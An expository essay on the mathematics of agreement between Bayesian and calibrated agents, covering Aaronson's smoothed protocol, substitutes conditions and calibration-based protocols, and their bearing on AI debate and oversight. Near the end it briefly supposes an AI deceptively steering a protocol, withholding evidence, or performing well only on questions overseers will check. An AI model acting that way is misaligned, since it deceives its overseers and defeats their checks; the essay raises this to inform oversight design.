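Even with both abilities, wannabes can't imitate the protocols described so far. Take the 2-bit version with ε = 0.1, and suppose Charlie's estimate is 0.5. Alice should say "high" if her estimate is above 0.525. If her exact estimate is 0.525000001, she needs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁷ samples to tell which side of the threshold it is on, because the average of k samples is typically off by up to 1/(2√k). With more evidence, the gap between her estimate and the threshold can be exponentially small. If she guesses, she will often send the wrong word, and the referee will catch the error by calculating her exact estimate. Rounding estimates to a few digits doesn't help, because she would still have to tell which side of a rounding threshold her estimate is on.

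Aaronson's solution is the *smoothed standard protocol*, in which all agents, including ideal ones, add random noise to their messages. Alice first rounds her estimate to a fine grid, then adds a random offset between −w and w, where w is between ε/50 and ε/40. The offset has a triangular distribution, with the probability highest at zero and falling linearly to zero at −w and w. For ε = 0.1, the offset is at most 0.0025 in either direction.

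If Alice's sampled estimate is off by η, her triangle shifts by η, which changes the probabilities of her messages by at most η/w in total. An error of one hundredth of the noise width therefore gives the referee an advantage of at most 1%. In the 2-bit version, even a tiny error could change her message.

The shape of the noise affects how the listener interprets the message. When Bob hears the number m, he weights each piece of evidence Alice might have by how likely she would be to send m if she had it. If her estimate would then be a, the weight is 1 − |m − a|/w, or zero if m and a are more than w apart. Bob knows a only approximately, but a small error in a causes only a small error in the weight. With uniform noise, the weight would drop from 1 to 0 at the edge of the range, and the threshold problem would return. Gaussian noise would also work, but Aaronson found it harder to analyse.

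Ideal agents who use the smoothed protocol reach (ε, δ)-agreement within 2/(δε²) messages, at most twice the original bound. The proof again tracks the average square of Charlie's estimate. Alice's message is within 2w of her estimate, allowing w for the noise and at most w for the rounding. Charlie is therefore within 4w of Alice after her message and within 4w of Bob after his reply. If Alice and Bob were more than ε apart, Charlie must have moved by more than ε − 8w, which is at least 0.8ε. Each message sent before agreement therefore adds more than 0.64δε² to the average square, which cannot exceed 1.

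For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 messages, or about 390 given that the average square can rise by at most 1/4. With ζ = 0.00001, the grid that Aaronson's proof requires makes each message only about 40 bits long. A judge in Charlie's position can still copy down the last number, which is within ε/20 of the speaker's estimate, so only the speakers do the extra computation.

### Building a tree of samples

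To interpret Alice's first message, Bob needs to know what she would have said in each state he considers possible. To interpret her second, he needs to know how she would have interpreted his reply, which depends on what she thinks he might know, and so on. Each agent prepares for this by building a tree of samples before they exchange any messages. Bob draws K pieces of evidence that Alice might have. For each of these, he draws K pieces of evidence that she would think he might have, and he continues until the tree has one level for every message. When a message arrives, the listener reweights the tree's branches without drawing new samples.

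The two-bit example from earlier shows how this works. Alice sees x, Bob sees y, and both estimate (2x + y)/3. Let both bits be 1 and K = 3. For illustration, we use w = 0.25, which is far wider than Aaronson allows, and we ignore the rounding.

Alice needs only one level of samples for her first message. She draws three values of y and gets 1, 0 and 0. With x = 1, the quantity is 1, 2/3 and 2/3 for these draws, so her estimate is their average, 0.78. The exact figure is 0.83. She adds a little noise and sends 0.80.

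Bob needs two levels. He has drawn three values of x, and for each of them three values of y that Alice might consider possible:

| Bob's sample of x | Samples of y within that branch | Estimate Alice would hold | Weight after hearing 0.80 | Value of the quantity, given Bob's y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1 |

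Before Alice spoke, Bob would have averaged the last column with equal weights and estimated 0.78. Now he gives the middle branch no weight, because Alice would not have sent 0.80 if she held x = 0. His weighted average is 1, which is correct. He adds his own noise and might send 1.06, since the protocol allows messages slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.

In the example, an ideal agent would give the first and third branches the same weight, because both have x = 1. Bob's weights differ because he worked out Alice's estimate from only three samples each time. This error makes no difference here, but in a longer conversation such errors affect the calculations at the next level up. The message also made one of Bob's three branches useless. If he had drawn x = 0 all three times, which happens one time in eight, he would have had no usable branches and could not have formed an estimate.

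If a message has probability q from the listener's point of view, the listener needs about 1/q samples to find one that fits it. Aaronson's proof relies on unlikely messages being rarely sent. But in a conversation of R messages, the listener must find samples that fit all of them, and the tree is so large that it almost certainly contains some branches with tiny weights and bad estimates. Most of the proof shows that the good branches outweigh these.

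### The cost

The size of the tree follows from how errors grow. In Aaronson's analysis, each level of the tree can multiply the errors from the level below by roughly (1/w)^(R/2), leaving out smaller factors. Over R levels, this comes to (1/w)^(R²/2). Sampling error shrinks only as 1/√K, so K must be around (1/w)^(R²) to compensate. A tree with R levels has about K^R samples, or (1/w)^(R³). Since R is about 2/(δε²), the exponent R³ is 8/(δ³ε⁶). With the constants that Aaronson gives, the number of subroutine calls is of order

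exp( 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²) ).

This formula does not include the number of bits of evidence, so if the evidence doubles, each call may take longer, but the number of calls stays the same.

For ε = δ = 1/2, which only requires the estimates to be within 1/2 of each other half the time, the conversation has at most 16 messages, and Aaronson puts the number of calls at more than 2^36,864. The observable universe has about 2^265 atoms. In Aaronson's example of a world with 2^10,000 states, an agent that could look up the prior probability of every state would do far less work by going through all of them than by running the simulation. The simulation takes less work only when there is so much evidence that neither method is feasible.

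The proof requires even more calls. Its last step raises a factor of ln K to the power 2R, but the inequality just before it implies a power of R² + 2R. This correction adds another logarithmic term to the exponent in the total number of calls but does not otherwise change the dependence on 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2 and ζ = 0.00001, it raises the total to more than 2^100,000. Because the average square can rise by at most 1/4, the conversation can be shortened to four messages at these tolerances, but the corrected formula still gives roughly 2^2,200 calls.

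### Whether the cost can fall

Aaronson makes two replies. The first is that early algorithms are often impractical, but later ones are much better. For example, the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem might take n⁴⁰ steps. Aaronson conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could fall to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). At ε = δ = 1/2, this term would fall from 512 to 64 or 8. But at ε = δ = 0.1, even 1/(δε²) is 1,000, and taking 2^1,000 steps is no more practical than the original simulation. Agents who want ordinary precision need a method whose running time is not exponential.

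The second reply seems more important to me. The tree is so large because Aaronson never assumes that agents can sample *given the messages so far*, so they have to draw huge numbers of states from their initial beliefs and keep the few that fit the conversation. Real agents probably have some ability to sample given the messages, since they can already sample when the conversation starts and have presumably had other conversations before.

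Aaronson's simulation takes exponential computation only because the agents cannot sample directly from the correct posterior, given their evidence and everything both agents have said. Suppose an agent could draw k such samples before each message. It would then need no tree. The average of the samples is typically off by at most 1/(2√k), so over R messages the referee's advantage is at most R/(2w√k). Taking k = R²/(4w²ζ²) keeps this advantage to at most ζ. For ε = δ = 1/2 and ζ = 0.01, that is about six billion samples per message, which is a lot of computation but still practical. The number of samples grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

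Whether agents can have this ability depends on the structure of their beliefs. Nayebi gives the example of a world of independent random bits. If an agent learns some of the bits, it can quickly fix those and draw the others separately. However, a message in an agreement protocol, such as an estimate of 0.7, normally constrains many bits at once rather than revealing individual ones. Finding combinations that fit the message can be much harder.

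Later work has not made the simulation practical. Nayebi extends the sampling trees and the triangular noise to several agents and several quantities, without assuming a common prior. The computation required remains exponential even when the agents share a prior. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for sampling-tree protocols, but it relies on differences between the agents' priors, so it does not apply to Aaronson's setting.

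Bedaywi and colleagues avoid trees by solving a different problem. Their agents want to make a good decision rather than agree, and they start with a complete table of the probability and payoff of every combination of observations. An algorithm sorts each agent's observations into a limited number of classes, so that any short conversation about the classes has nearly the same value as one about the full observations. The agents then only need to tell each other their classes. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of possible observations, but n bits of evidence allow 2ⁿ observations, so it is no faster than Aaronson's simulation when the agents have a lot of evidence.

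The same paper proves that some of the difficulty is unavoidable unless P = NP. If the best protocol for reaching perfect decisions on a problem needs C bits, however hard that protocol is to find, then no polynomial-time method can always find one that uses fewer than about 2^C bits. This result covers only perfect decisions, so it does not rule out an efficient simulation of approximate agreement. Aaronson asked for either a practical simulation or a proof that none exists, and neither appears to have been found yet.

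### Two language models in conversation

Given a transcript and some private evidence, a language model can generate many guesses about what the other side has seen, each within seconds. This is close to the ability that Aaronson's agents lack. A developer can also prompt the model to answer as if it held the other side's evidence. If the guesses were samples from the correct posterior, two honest models could follow the smoothed protocol without building any trees.

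A model's guesses may be biased because they come from whatever distribution its training produced, and drawing more of them reduces random error but not bias. If bias shifts the model's estimate by 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the shift is at least four times the noise width, so every message the model sends lies outside the range that an ideal agent with the same evidence could have used. The referee would identify the model from its first message. Aaronson's relaxed assumptions do not cover this case, because they require an agent that can make its error arbitrarily small by working longer.

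A model that fails the test might still reach agreement, since passing the test is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. But then the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement or to trust it when it happens. Two copies of one model share biases and may agree quickly for that reason alone, like the two agents who always answer 1/3.

A developer also can't run the test, because the referee has to know what an ideal Bayesian would have said, and calculating that is the original problem. But a developer can compare a model's stated probabilities with how often the events occur. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* therefore replaces Bayesian reasoning with a form of calibration, which is much easier to meet.

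## Cases where agents agree quickly on a poor estimate

Agents who calculate perfectly can still agree on a useless estimate. Let x and y be independent fair bits, and let f be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Alice sees x and Bob sees y. Whatever x is, y is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so Alice's estimate of f is 1/2. Bob's is 1/2 for the same reason, so they agree exactly before either speaks.

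Exchanging estimates does not help, because Alice would announce 1/2 in every state. Her message therefore rules nothing out, and neither does Bob's reply. After a million rounds their expected squared error is still 1/4, the same as for someone with no evidence. But if Alice had told Bob the value of x, he would have known the answer. In the earlier example with (2x + y)/3, agents with the same two bits reached the exact answer in two messages.

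Aaronson's theorem holds in both examples, because it guarantees only that the estimates will match. Each message that changes an estimate lowers the expected squared error, but here no message changes either estimate. Accuracy depends on how close the agents' estimates are to the *pooled estimate*, which is what someone with both agents' evidence would believe.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

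In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner prove that agents who agree are also close to the pooled estimate if their evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes. This condition, under which agreement also lasts, captures the idea that evidence has diminishing returns. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of medical tests. If test B tends to give a false positive whenever test A does, B adds little to A. Tests for different subtypes of a disease may instead complement each other.

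The value of evidence here is the amount by which it lowers the expected squared error. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's estimates, p the pooled estimate, and c the estimate of Charlie, the outside observer. The agents' evidence is *substitutes* if

average of (p − b)² ≤ average of (a − c)².

The left side is the value of Alice's evidence to Bob, and the right side is its value to Charlie, who has no evidence. Both are easy to calculate in small examples:

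| What the agents see and estimate | Value of Alice's evidence to Charlie | Value of Alice's evidence to Bob | Substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the same fair bit and estimate it | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| Each has a 90% accurate test for a condition that half of people have | 0.16 | 0.035 | Yes |
| Each sees one fair bit; they estimate (2x + y)/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | Yes, just |
| Each sees one fair bit; f is 1 only if both are 1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | No |
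| Each has a 90% accurate test for a condition that 1% of people have | 0.00065 | 0.0029 | No |
| Each sees one fair bit; f is 1 if they differ | 0 | 0.25 | No |

The two rows about medical tests differ only in how common the disease is. When it is rare, one positive result is probably a false alarm, and the second test is worth more than four times as much as the first. Two doctors who each have a positive result will both say 8%, although the pooled estimate is 45%. If they keep talking, one more message corrects this, because each doctor can tell from the other's 8% that the other test was also positive. Exclusive-or is the only row in which agents who announce their estimates honestly never reach the pooled estimate, so evidence that fails the condition does not always lead to a poor agreement.

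*Rectangle substitutes* is a stronger condition that requires the inequality to hold even when Alice's evidence is known to lie in a set S and Bob's in a set T, for every choice of S and T. A conversation narrows down the evidence in this way, and evidence that started out as substitutes can stop being substitutes.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner show this with an example in which both agents see a coin flip and each gets a private bit. The two bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and 10% of the time if it lands tails. The agents estimate the chance that the bits differ, so both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails. At the start, Alice's evidence is worth 0.16 to Charlie, mainly because it includes the coin, and 0.09 to Bob, so the inequality holds. But once Alice has said "10%", everyone knows the coin landed heads. Her private bit is then worth nothing to Charlie and still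 worth 0.09 to Bob. The agents stay at 10% forever, although together they know for certain whether the bits differ. Agents can therefore get stuck on a confident estimate as well as on 1/2.

### Why agreement is then enough

If the agents' evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes, the standard protocol ends after two messages. Suppose Alice announces her exact estimate a, and let S be the set of all evidence that would have led her to announce it. Charlie's estimate is now also a, so learning which evidence in S she has would not improve it. By the inequality, it would not improve Bob's estimate either, so his reply is the pooled estimate. If ideal agents' estimates are still changing after two messages, their evidence cannot be rectangle substitutes.

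The proof that agreement implies accuracy uses an approximate version of this argument. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into N short intervals and tell Bob which one contains Alice's estimate. If their estimates are already close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob could have guessed it and his estimate hardly moves. Once he knows the interval, the rest of Alice's evidence can improve his estimate only slightly, by at most the spread of her estimates within that interval. So Bob's estimate must already have been close to the pooled estimate.

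Narrow intervals leave less of Alice's evidence unsaid, but they make it more likely that a boundary falls between the two estimates. If D is the average squared gap between the estimates, these two effects contribute at most 4/N² and 2N√D to Bob's average squared distance from the pooled estimate. Choosing N = D^(−1/6) gives a total of

6D^(1/3).

This guarantee is weak. Even for someone with no evidence, the average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 1/4, so the bound is informative only if the agents' estimates are typically within about 0.0085 of each other. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the estimates must be within about 0.00007 of each other. The standard protocol might need 54 million messages to get that close, based on the general limit on how far the average square can rise.

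Under the same condition, though, the agents can do far better if each sends its opening estimate rounded to the nearest 0.1. Each message takes four bits, and both agents will typically end up within 0.1 of the pooled estimate. A single short exchange is therefore enough for accuracy here, but matching estimates are a poor test of it.

The theorem also covers evidence that nearly satisfies the condition. If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, however the conversation divides the evidence, the bound rises by δ. For exclusive-or, δ is 1/4 and D is 0, so the bound is 1/4, which equals the agents' average squared distance from the pooled estimate.

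Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner extend their results to other measures of error, because squared error can be small even when a disagreement is important. If Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at 1%, their squared gap is only 0.0001. Their disagreement is large under a measure based on the ratio of probabilities, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the matching version of rectangle substitutes, agreement by that measure also implies accuracy.

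### What agreement guarantees for any evidence

Even without substitutes, lasting agreement guarantees some accuracy. Suppose the agents have reached an estimate v that no further announcement would change. Alice's evidence doesn't tell her whether f is more likely to be above or below v on average, since v is already her best estimate. The same is true of Bob. The error f − v is therefore uncorrelated with every function g of Alice's evidence and every function h of Bob's, which gives

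average of (f − g − h)² = average of (f − v)² + average of (v − g − h)².

So v is at least as accurate as the best sum of one function of Alice's evidence and one of Bob's. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) notes the same property in least-squares regression, where the error is uncorrelated with every input, including another learner's prediction. Since (2x + y)/3 is such a sum, any estimate of it that the agents keep agreeing on must be exactly right. For exclusive-or, the best sum is the constant 1/2, so v is only guaranteed to be at least as accurate as a guess that ignores all the evidence.

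*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for conversations of limited length. After K rounds, two Bayesians' expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear function of their combined evidence by at most order K^(−1/6). This holds for any prior, provided the function's weights are bounded. Making this limit ten times smaller takes a million times as many rounds.

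Their general result replaces substitutes with a *weak-learning condition*. If some function of the combined evidence beats the best constant guess by γ in expected squared error, then some function of Alice's evidence alone or of Bob's alone must beat it by at least w(γ), where w(γ) is positive but may be much smaller than γ. For bounded linear functions, w(γ) is of order γ². If substitutes holds for the same functions, weak learning holds with w(γ) = γ/2, so weak learning is the less demanding condition. Exclusive-or still violates it, because the combined evidence beats the best constant guess by 1/4 and neither agent's evidence alone beats that guess at all.

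Agents may also have to talk for a long time before the guarantee applies. Suppose s is a fair bit that neither agent sees. Bob has a meter that shows s plus an offset between 0 and 9, and Alice knows the offset. Together they could find s by subtracting the offset from the meter reading. Alice's opening estimate is always 1/2, and Bob's reply is also 1/2 unless his meter shows 0 or 10, which happens 10% of the time. After a reply of 1/2, Alice knows s only if her offset is 0 or 9. Each further "1/2" rules out the two most extreme remaining cases, so the messages reveal s by the eleventh. If the offset can be anything up to 999, the agents say "1/2" about 500 times on average, although Alice could state the offset in ten bits.

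Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that interaction is necessary. In their example, Alice's evidence has no correlation with the answer and Bob's has very little, but subtracting one from the other gives the answer exactly. No rule for combining the two opening predictions can match the best linear function of the combined evidence.

### Agreement on an action

In the *communication game* that Bedaywi and colleagues study, Alice and Bob each make a private observation and exchange bits. Charlie sees only their messages and chooses an action. All three receive the same payoff, which depends on the action and both observations. The game's *communication complexity*, C, is the smallest number of bits that lets Charlie choose perfectly.

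In one version of Aumann's process, the agents announce the action they think best instead of an estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 1,023, and Charlie has to name the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,024. A correct answer pays 1 if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Given either number alone, all 1,024 answers are equally likely, so the small bonus makes 0 the best choice for both agents. They agree on 0 immediately, never change their minds, and are right in one game out of 1,024 on average. If Alice and Bob each announced their number in a ten-bit message, Charlie would be right every time. With a divisor of 2 instead of 1,024, the game is exclusive-or with a small bonus for 0.

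The payoff from agreement can be as low as about 2^(−C/2) even when perfect play would yield nearly 1. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, if payoffs are never negative, two agents in lasting agreement receive at least 2^(−C/2) times the payoff from perfect play. The guarantee is weaker when more agents share the evidence, and for ten agents the factor is 2^(−0.9C).

Their own protocol sorts each agent's observations into classes and does not rely on agreement. It uses a simplified game that replaces every payoff with its average over a pair of classes, one for each agent. The classes must be fine enough that, for any action and any sets S and T of observations, the contribution to the expected payoff differs by at most ε between the two games.

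In the exclusive-or example, suppose each agent's observations are all in one class. The answer "same" then has a payoff of 1/2 for every pair of bits in the simplified game. When both bits are 0, which has probability 1/4, it contributes 1/8 to the expected payoff in the simplified game but 1/4 in the original. The difference is 1/8, so the classes are too coarse if ε is below 1/8. Splitting only Alice's observations leaves every average at 1/2, so the algorithm must split Bob's too. The agents then reveal their bits when they announce their classes, and Charlie knows the answer.

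If there are m possible actions and a loss of δ is acceptable, the protocol uses on the order of 2^C × min(m, 2^C)/δ² bits, regardless of how many observations are possible. For C = 20, m = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 200 million bits, before any constant factor.

The protocol needs weaker assumptions than the agreement results, because it works whenever a short, useful conversation exists. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that such a conversation exists whenever the weak learning condition holds. Exclusive-or also has a two-bit solution, even though it satisfies neither the weak learning condition nor the substitutes condition. However, the agents must want the same outcome, which opposing debaters do not.

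### What early agreement means for a judge

A judge who hears only the estimates "1/2, 1/2, 1/2" cannot tell which of three kinds of question the speakers are discussing. It might be about a coin that nobody has seen, so that 1/2 is the best possible answer. It might be an exclusive-or, which the speakers could settle immediately by sharing their evidence but will never settle by exchanging estimates. Or it might be like the meter with the unknown offset, where they will reach the answer if they keep exchanging estimates.

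Charlie knows the prior and can calculate how much the pooled evidence would help. A real judge could ask each speaker how far its estimate would typically move if it saw the other's evidence. An honest Bayesian would answer 0 in the unseen-coin case and 1/2 in the exclusive-or case. The judge would then know when to ask for the evidence itself.

The judge also has to ask about the right part of the evidence. Bedaywi and colleagues describe games in which Alice has one of n numbers and Charlie must say whether it belongs to a certain set. One well-chosen bit from Alice is enough for Charlie to answer correctly. But for some sets, if Alice instead uses k bits to report which of 2^k randomly chosen groups contains her number, Charlie is right on average at most (1 + √(2^k/n))/2 of the time. With a million numbers and ten bits, that is about 52%.

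All of this assumes that speakers are honest. Collina and colleagues warn that a capable AI might deceptively steer their protocols towards outcomes its human partner does not want. Speakers may also gain by holding evidence back. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner cite a result by Chen and Waggoner on prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome. Roughly, the market has an equilibrium in which all traders reveal their evidence at the first opportunity if and only if that evidence satisfies a strong form of the substitutes condition.

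A judge with its own view does not necessarily gain by combining it with a model's, either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the benefit of combining human and model forecasts depends on both how accurate each is and how their errors correlate. Across a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet the conditions for a gain, and prompting them to make different errors had limited effect.

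### Which debate questions are like exclusive-or

Several measurements of the same thing are often close to substitutes. If two witnesses saw the same event, or two laboratories measured the same quantity, the second report usually adds less than the first. A judge who stops when the reports match loses little accuracy, unless the claim was very unlikely to begin with, as with the test for a rare condition.

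Other questions depend on several things all being true. Suppose two changes to a program are each harmless alone but could together open a security hole. The hole exists only if both changes contribute to it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. Alice has reviewed one change and Bob the other. If both changes contribute, the hole exists, but Alice and Bob each put the risk at 1%. If Alice announced her exact estimate, Bob would know the hole exists, because she would have said 0% if her change did not contribute. But if they round to the nearest 10%, both say 0% and the judge hears them agree. Aaronson's guarantee allows this error because the prior probability of such a case is one in 10,000.

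A proof also needs all of its steps to hold, but a debate about a proof can be very short, because a critic who finds one false step can show it to the judge, who doesn't need to read the others.

Exclusive-or is harder because no single step settles the answer. Suppose several lines of a long calculation may each have flipped the sign of the result. The final sign is right if the number of flips is even, so one unchecked line can leave the judge's estimate at 1/2 even after the judge has read all the others. If Alice has checked the first half and Bob the second, exchanging estimates of the final answer may not improve either estimate.

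Two debaters who have both checked every line can still settle the question quickly, using the method from Irving and colleagues' debate about counting primes. Alice only has to state whether the number of flips in each part is odd or even. For 1,000 lines, they narrow the dispute to a single line after about ten rounds, and the judge checks only that line. The debaters succeed because they make claims about parts of the problem, whereas Aaronson's agents only report their estimates of the final answer.

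## Agreement between calibrated predictors, in theory and in language-model tests

A developer can check a language model's calibration, for example by measuring how often it was right when it gave 70% confidence, but not whether it reasons as a Bayesian would. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth prove that two well-calibrated predictors agree about as quickly as Aaronson's Bayesian agents do.

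### Calibration within a conversation

The paper's main example is a doctor and a predictive model that estimate outcomes for the same patients. The model was trained on far more cases than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day brings a new patient and an unknown quantity y between 0 and 1, such as whether a treatment will work. The model gives the first estimate, and the two take turns until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Both then receive the value of y. The theorem requires no prior and holds for any order of patients, even one that an adversary picks.

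A predictor is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v turn out true. *Conversation calibration* requires this in every round, separately for each number that the other party might have announced just before. Write pₜ for the predictor's estimate in a given round on day t, and qₜ for the other party's estimate in the round before. For every round and all values v and v′, the condition is

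Σₜ 1[pₜ = v] · 1[qₜ = v′] · (pₜ − yₜ) = 0.

The sum covers the days on which the conversation reached that round, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if the model answers 60% after the doctor has said 30%, the treatment must work on 60% of the days when this happens.

A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition against any partner, because its estimates are right on average given everything it has seen and heard. Conversation calibration only requires estimates to be right on average given the last two numbers. If the parties announce numbers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 121 pairs to check in each round. A Bayesian's estimates must be right on average after every possible transcript, and ten such messages have about 26 billion possible transcripts.

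A predictor can be conversation-calibrated without using its evidence. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, a model that always repeats the doctor's last number is too, because the treatment works on 30% of the days when the doctor says 30%. The two agree at once, but the model contributes nothing beyond its opening estimate.

### Why disagreement lowers the error

Aaronson's proof tracks the average squared estimate under the common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* assumes no prior, so it tracks the average squared error over the days that actually occur. For Bayesians the two proofs are nearly the same, because the average squared error falls by as much as the average squared estimate rises.

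On the days when the doctor says 30% and the model replies 60%, the treatment works 60% of the time. Predicting the same number c on all these days gives an average squared error equal to the variance of y plus (c − 0.6)². The doctor's average squared error is therefore 0.33 and the model's is 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between their predictions.

On days when a reply differs from the previous estimate by more than ε, the average squared error therefore falls by more than ε². If such days make up more than a fraction δ of all days, the average over all days falls by more than δε² in that round. This average starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so after at most 1/(δε²) rounds the parties have agreed on all but a fraction δ of the days.

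This is Aaronson's bound, and it can be tightened by the same factor of four as his after the opening exchange, because a calibrated predictor's average squared error is at most 1/4. The proof also shows that conversation makes the estimates more accurate on average than either party's first estimate. They can still be far less accurate than the pooled estimate, as in the exclusive-or example, where both parties are conversation-calibrated if they say 1/2 forever.

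### Bounds for estimates and for actions

Real predictors are only approximately calibrated. Once their calibration errors are small enough, the paper's bounds are about twice as large as with exact calibration:

| What the parties announce | Most rounds needed with exact calibration | At ε = δ = 0.1 | At ε = δ = 0.1, with small calibration errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of one quantity | 1/(δε²) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
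| Estimates of d quantities | d/(δε²) | 10,000 for d = 10 | 20,000 for d = 10 |
| A recommended action | 1/(2δε) + 1 | 51 | 101 |

With d quantities, the parties agree when their estimates of every quantity are within ε of each other. The squared errors can add up to as much as d at the start, so agreement can take d times as long as with one quantity. Each party only has to be calibrated on each quantity separately, given the other's last estimate of that quantity.

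A doctor may find it easier to recommend a treatment than to state ten probabilities. In the version with actions, each party recommends the action with the highest expected payoff under its own forecast, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The conversation ends when each party expects the other's recommendation to have a payoff at most ε lower than its own. The calibration requirement is the same as before, except that it conditions on the last two recommendations instead of the last two numbers.

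When one party rejects a recommendation as more than ε worse than its own, it is right on average because it is calibrated, so the average payoff rises by more than ε on those days. A gap of 0.1 between actions raises the payoff by 0.1, whereas a gap of 0.1 between estimates reduces the squared error by only 0.01, so the bound for actions contains ε instead of ε². The bound also does not depend on how many quantities the decision involves.

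Because Bayesians are conversation-calibrated, these results also cover a single conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. At ε = δ = 0.1, such agents agree on an action within 3/(2δε) + 1 = 151 messages. But the action they agree on can still be wrong. In the earlier game, both agents always name the same remainder and are almost always wrong.

### Making a model conversation-calibrated

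*Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes a procedure, Converse, that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated. In the first round, Converse sends the model's own prediction. For later rounds, it keeps a separate forecaster for each combination of round number and narrow range of the other party's last estimate. If the doctor says 32% in round 2, the forecaster for "round 3, after 30% to 35%" supplies the reply, then updates its record when both parties learn y.

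Each forecaster chooses from a grid of numbers from 0 to 1. It finds two neighbouring numbers where, on average, its past forecasts of the lower number were not too high and its past forecasts of the upper number were not too low, and it can announce either. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 is never too high and a forecast of 1 is never too low. After T days, changing the forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated, whatever the outcomes were. For T = 10,000, that is an average change of at most about 0.02 per forecast.

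This takes very little computation but a great deal of data. With the constant in the proof, the number of days needed is (24/(δε²))³, or about 14 trillion conversations for ε = δ = 0.1, each followed by the true answer. The bound allows for an adversary who chooses the outcomes, and stable frequencies are much easier to learn. For 100 pairs of numbers and 100 conversations per pair, a rough estimate is that 10,000 conversations per round would give each frequency to within about 0.05.

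After the first round, however, the forecasters in Converse use only the round number, the doctor's last estimate and past outcomes, with no further information about the patient. If the doctor is calibrated and the frequencies are stable, Converse learns to forecast 30% when the doctor says 30%. Converse therefore turns any model into one that gives an opening estimate and then defers to the doctor. The theorem still holds, and the doctor may have learned something from the opening estimate, but the model has no influence after that.

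Collina and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition, *no conversation swap regret*. Over the days that share a given pair of last numbers, the predictor's squared error must be no higher than it would be using the best function of its own evidence from some chosen class. A model that ignored an informative blood test would fail, because a function of the test result would do better on the same days. The condition implies conversation calibration if the class includes all constant predictions. Together with the weak-learning condition from the previous section, it also makes the final estimates accurate.

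### More than two parties

With n parties, one acts as a hub. The hub must be conversation-calibrated with respect to each of the others, and the others only with respect to the hub. They stop when everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, so any two parties are within ε of each other. For ten parties who use steps of 0.1, the hub must keep 1,089 averages correct in each round. It would have to keep about 26 billion correct if it had to be calibrated given all nine of the others' numbers at once.

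The paper bounds the number of rounds by 2n/(δε²), with one party speaking in each round. Its proof seems to support only 4n²/(δε²). The key lemma shows that the average squared error falls by about δε²/(4n) over a full cycle in which all n parties speak, but the theorem applies this decrease to every message. For ten parties at ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 400,000 messages instead of 20,000.

### When nobody reveals the answer

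An overseer who learned the true answer after every conversation would have little need for the conversation, except to get the answer sooner. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* compares its setting to one in which language models discuss a question in good faith until they converge, and a judge then validates the result. The judge in that comparison corresponds to the revealed answer, whereas the judge in Irving and colleagues' debates does not know the answer.

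The judge's verdict cannot simply replace the truth as y. The theorem would still hold, because it does not depend on where y comes from, but the parties would be calibrated to the judge's verdicts rather than to the truth. They would soon agree on how likely the judge is to say yes, and they would agree just as closely on questions the judge gets wrong.

Training on questions with known answers is more promising. A developer could let two models discuss many such questions, learn how to correct their estimates, and apply the same corrections to questions without known answers. Collina and colleagues prove a version of their results for this case. If the training questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, the later conversations are also short and accurate on average, and nobody has to reveal any more answers.

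The training can't show that checkable and uncheckable questions are alike. Suppose a model that says 90% is right 85% of the time about short programs, which a developer can test, but only 60% of the time about subtle flaws in large systems. A correction learned from the short programs changes 90% to 85% for both. In the original procedure, the revealed answers would expose the error. With a fixed correction it would go undetected, and the transcripts may look the same. Checkable questions are also a biased sample, because developers can train models directly on them. A model that could identify which questions people would check could even keep a good record on those alone.

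An overseer could reduce this problem by choosing a few of the hard questions at random and having each one fully investigated. These would be a fair sample of the questions that matter. The method only works for questions that a full investigation can answer.

Even with perfect records, the guarantee holds only on average. At δ = 0.1, the parties may still disagree at the end of one conversation in ten. An overseer can see these disagreements and set those conversations aside, but confident errors on rare questions are harder to find. If one conversation in a thousand concerns a serious danger, a model could be wrong in all of those conversations and still have an almost perfect record.

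### What a recommendation leaves out

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that parties who exchange recommendations may agree sooner than parties who exchange estimates only because they tell each other less. Recommendations are therefore not necessarily the better choice, even though their bound is 51 rounds and the bound for estimates is 1,000.

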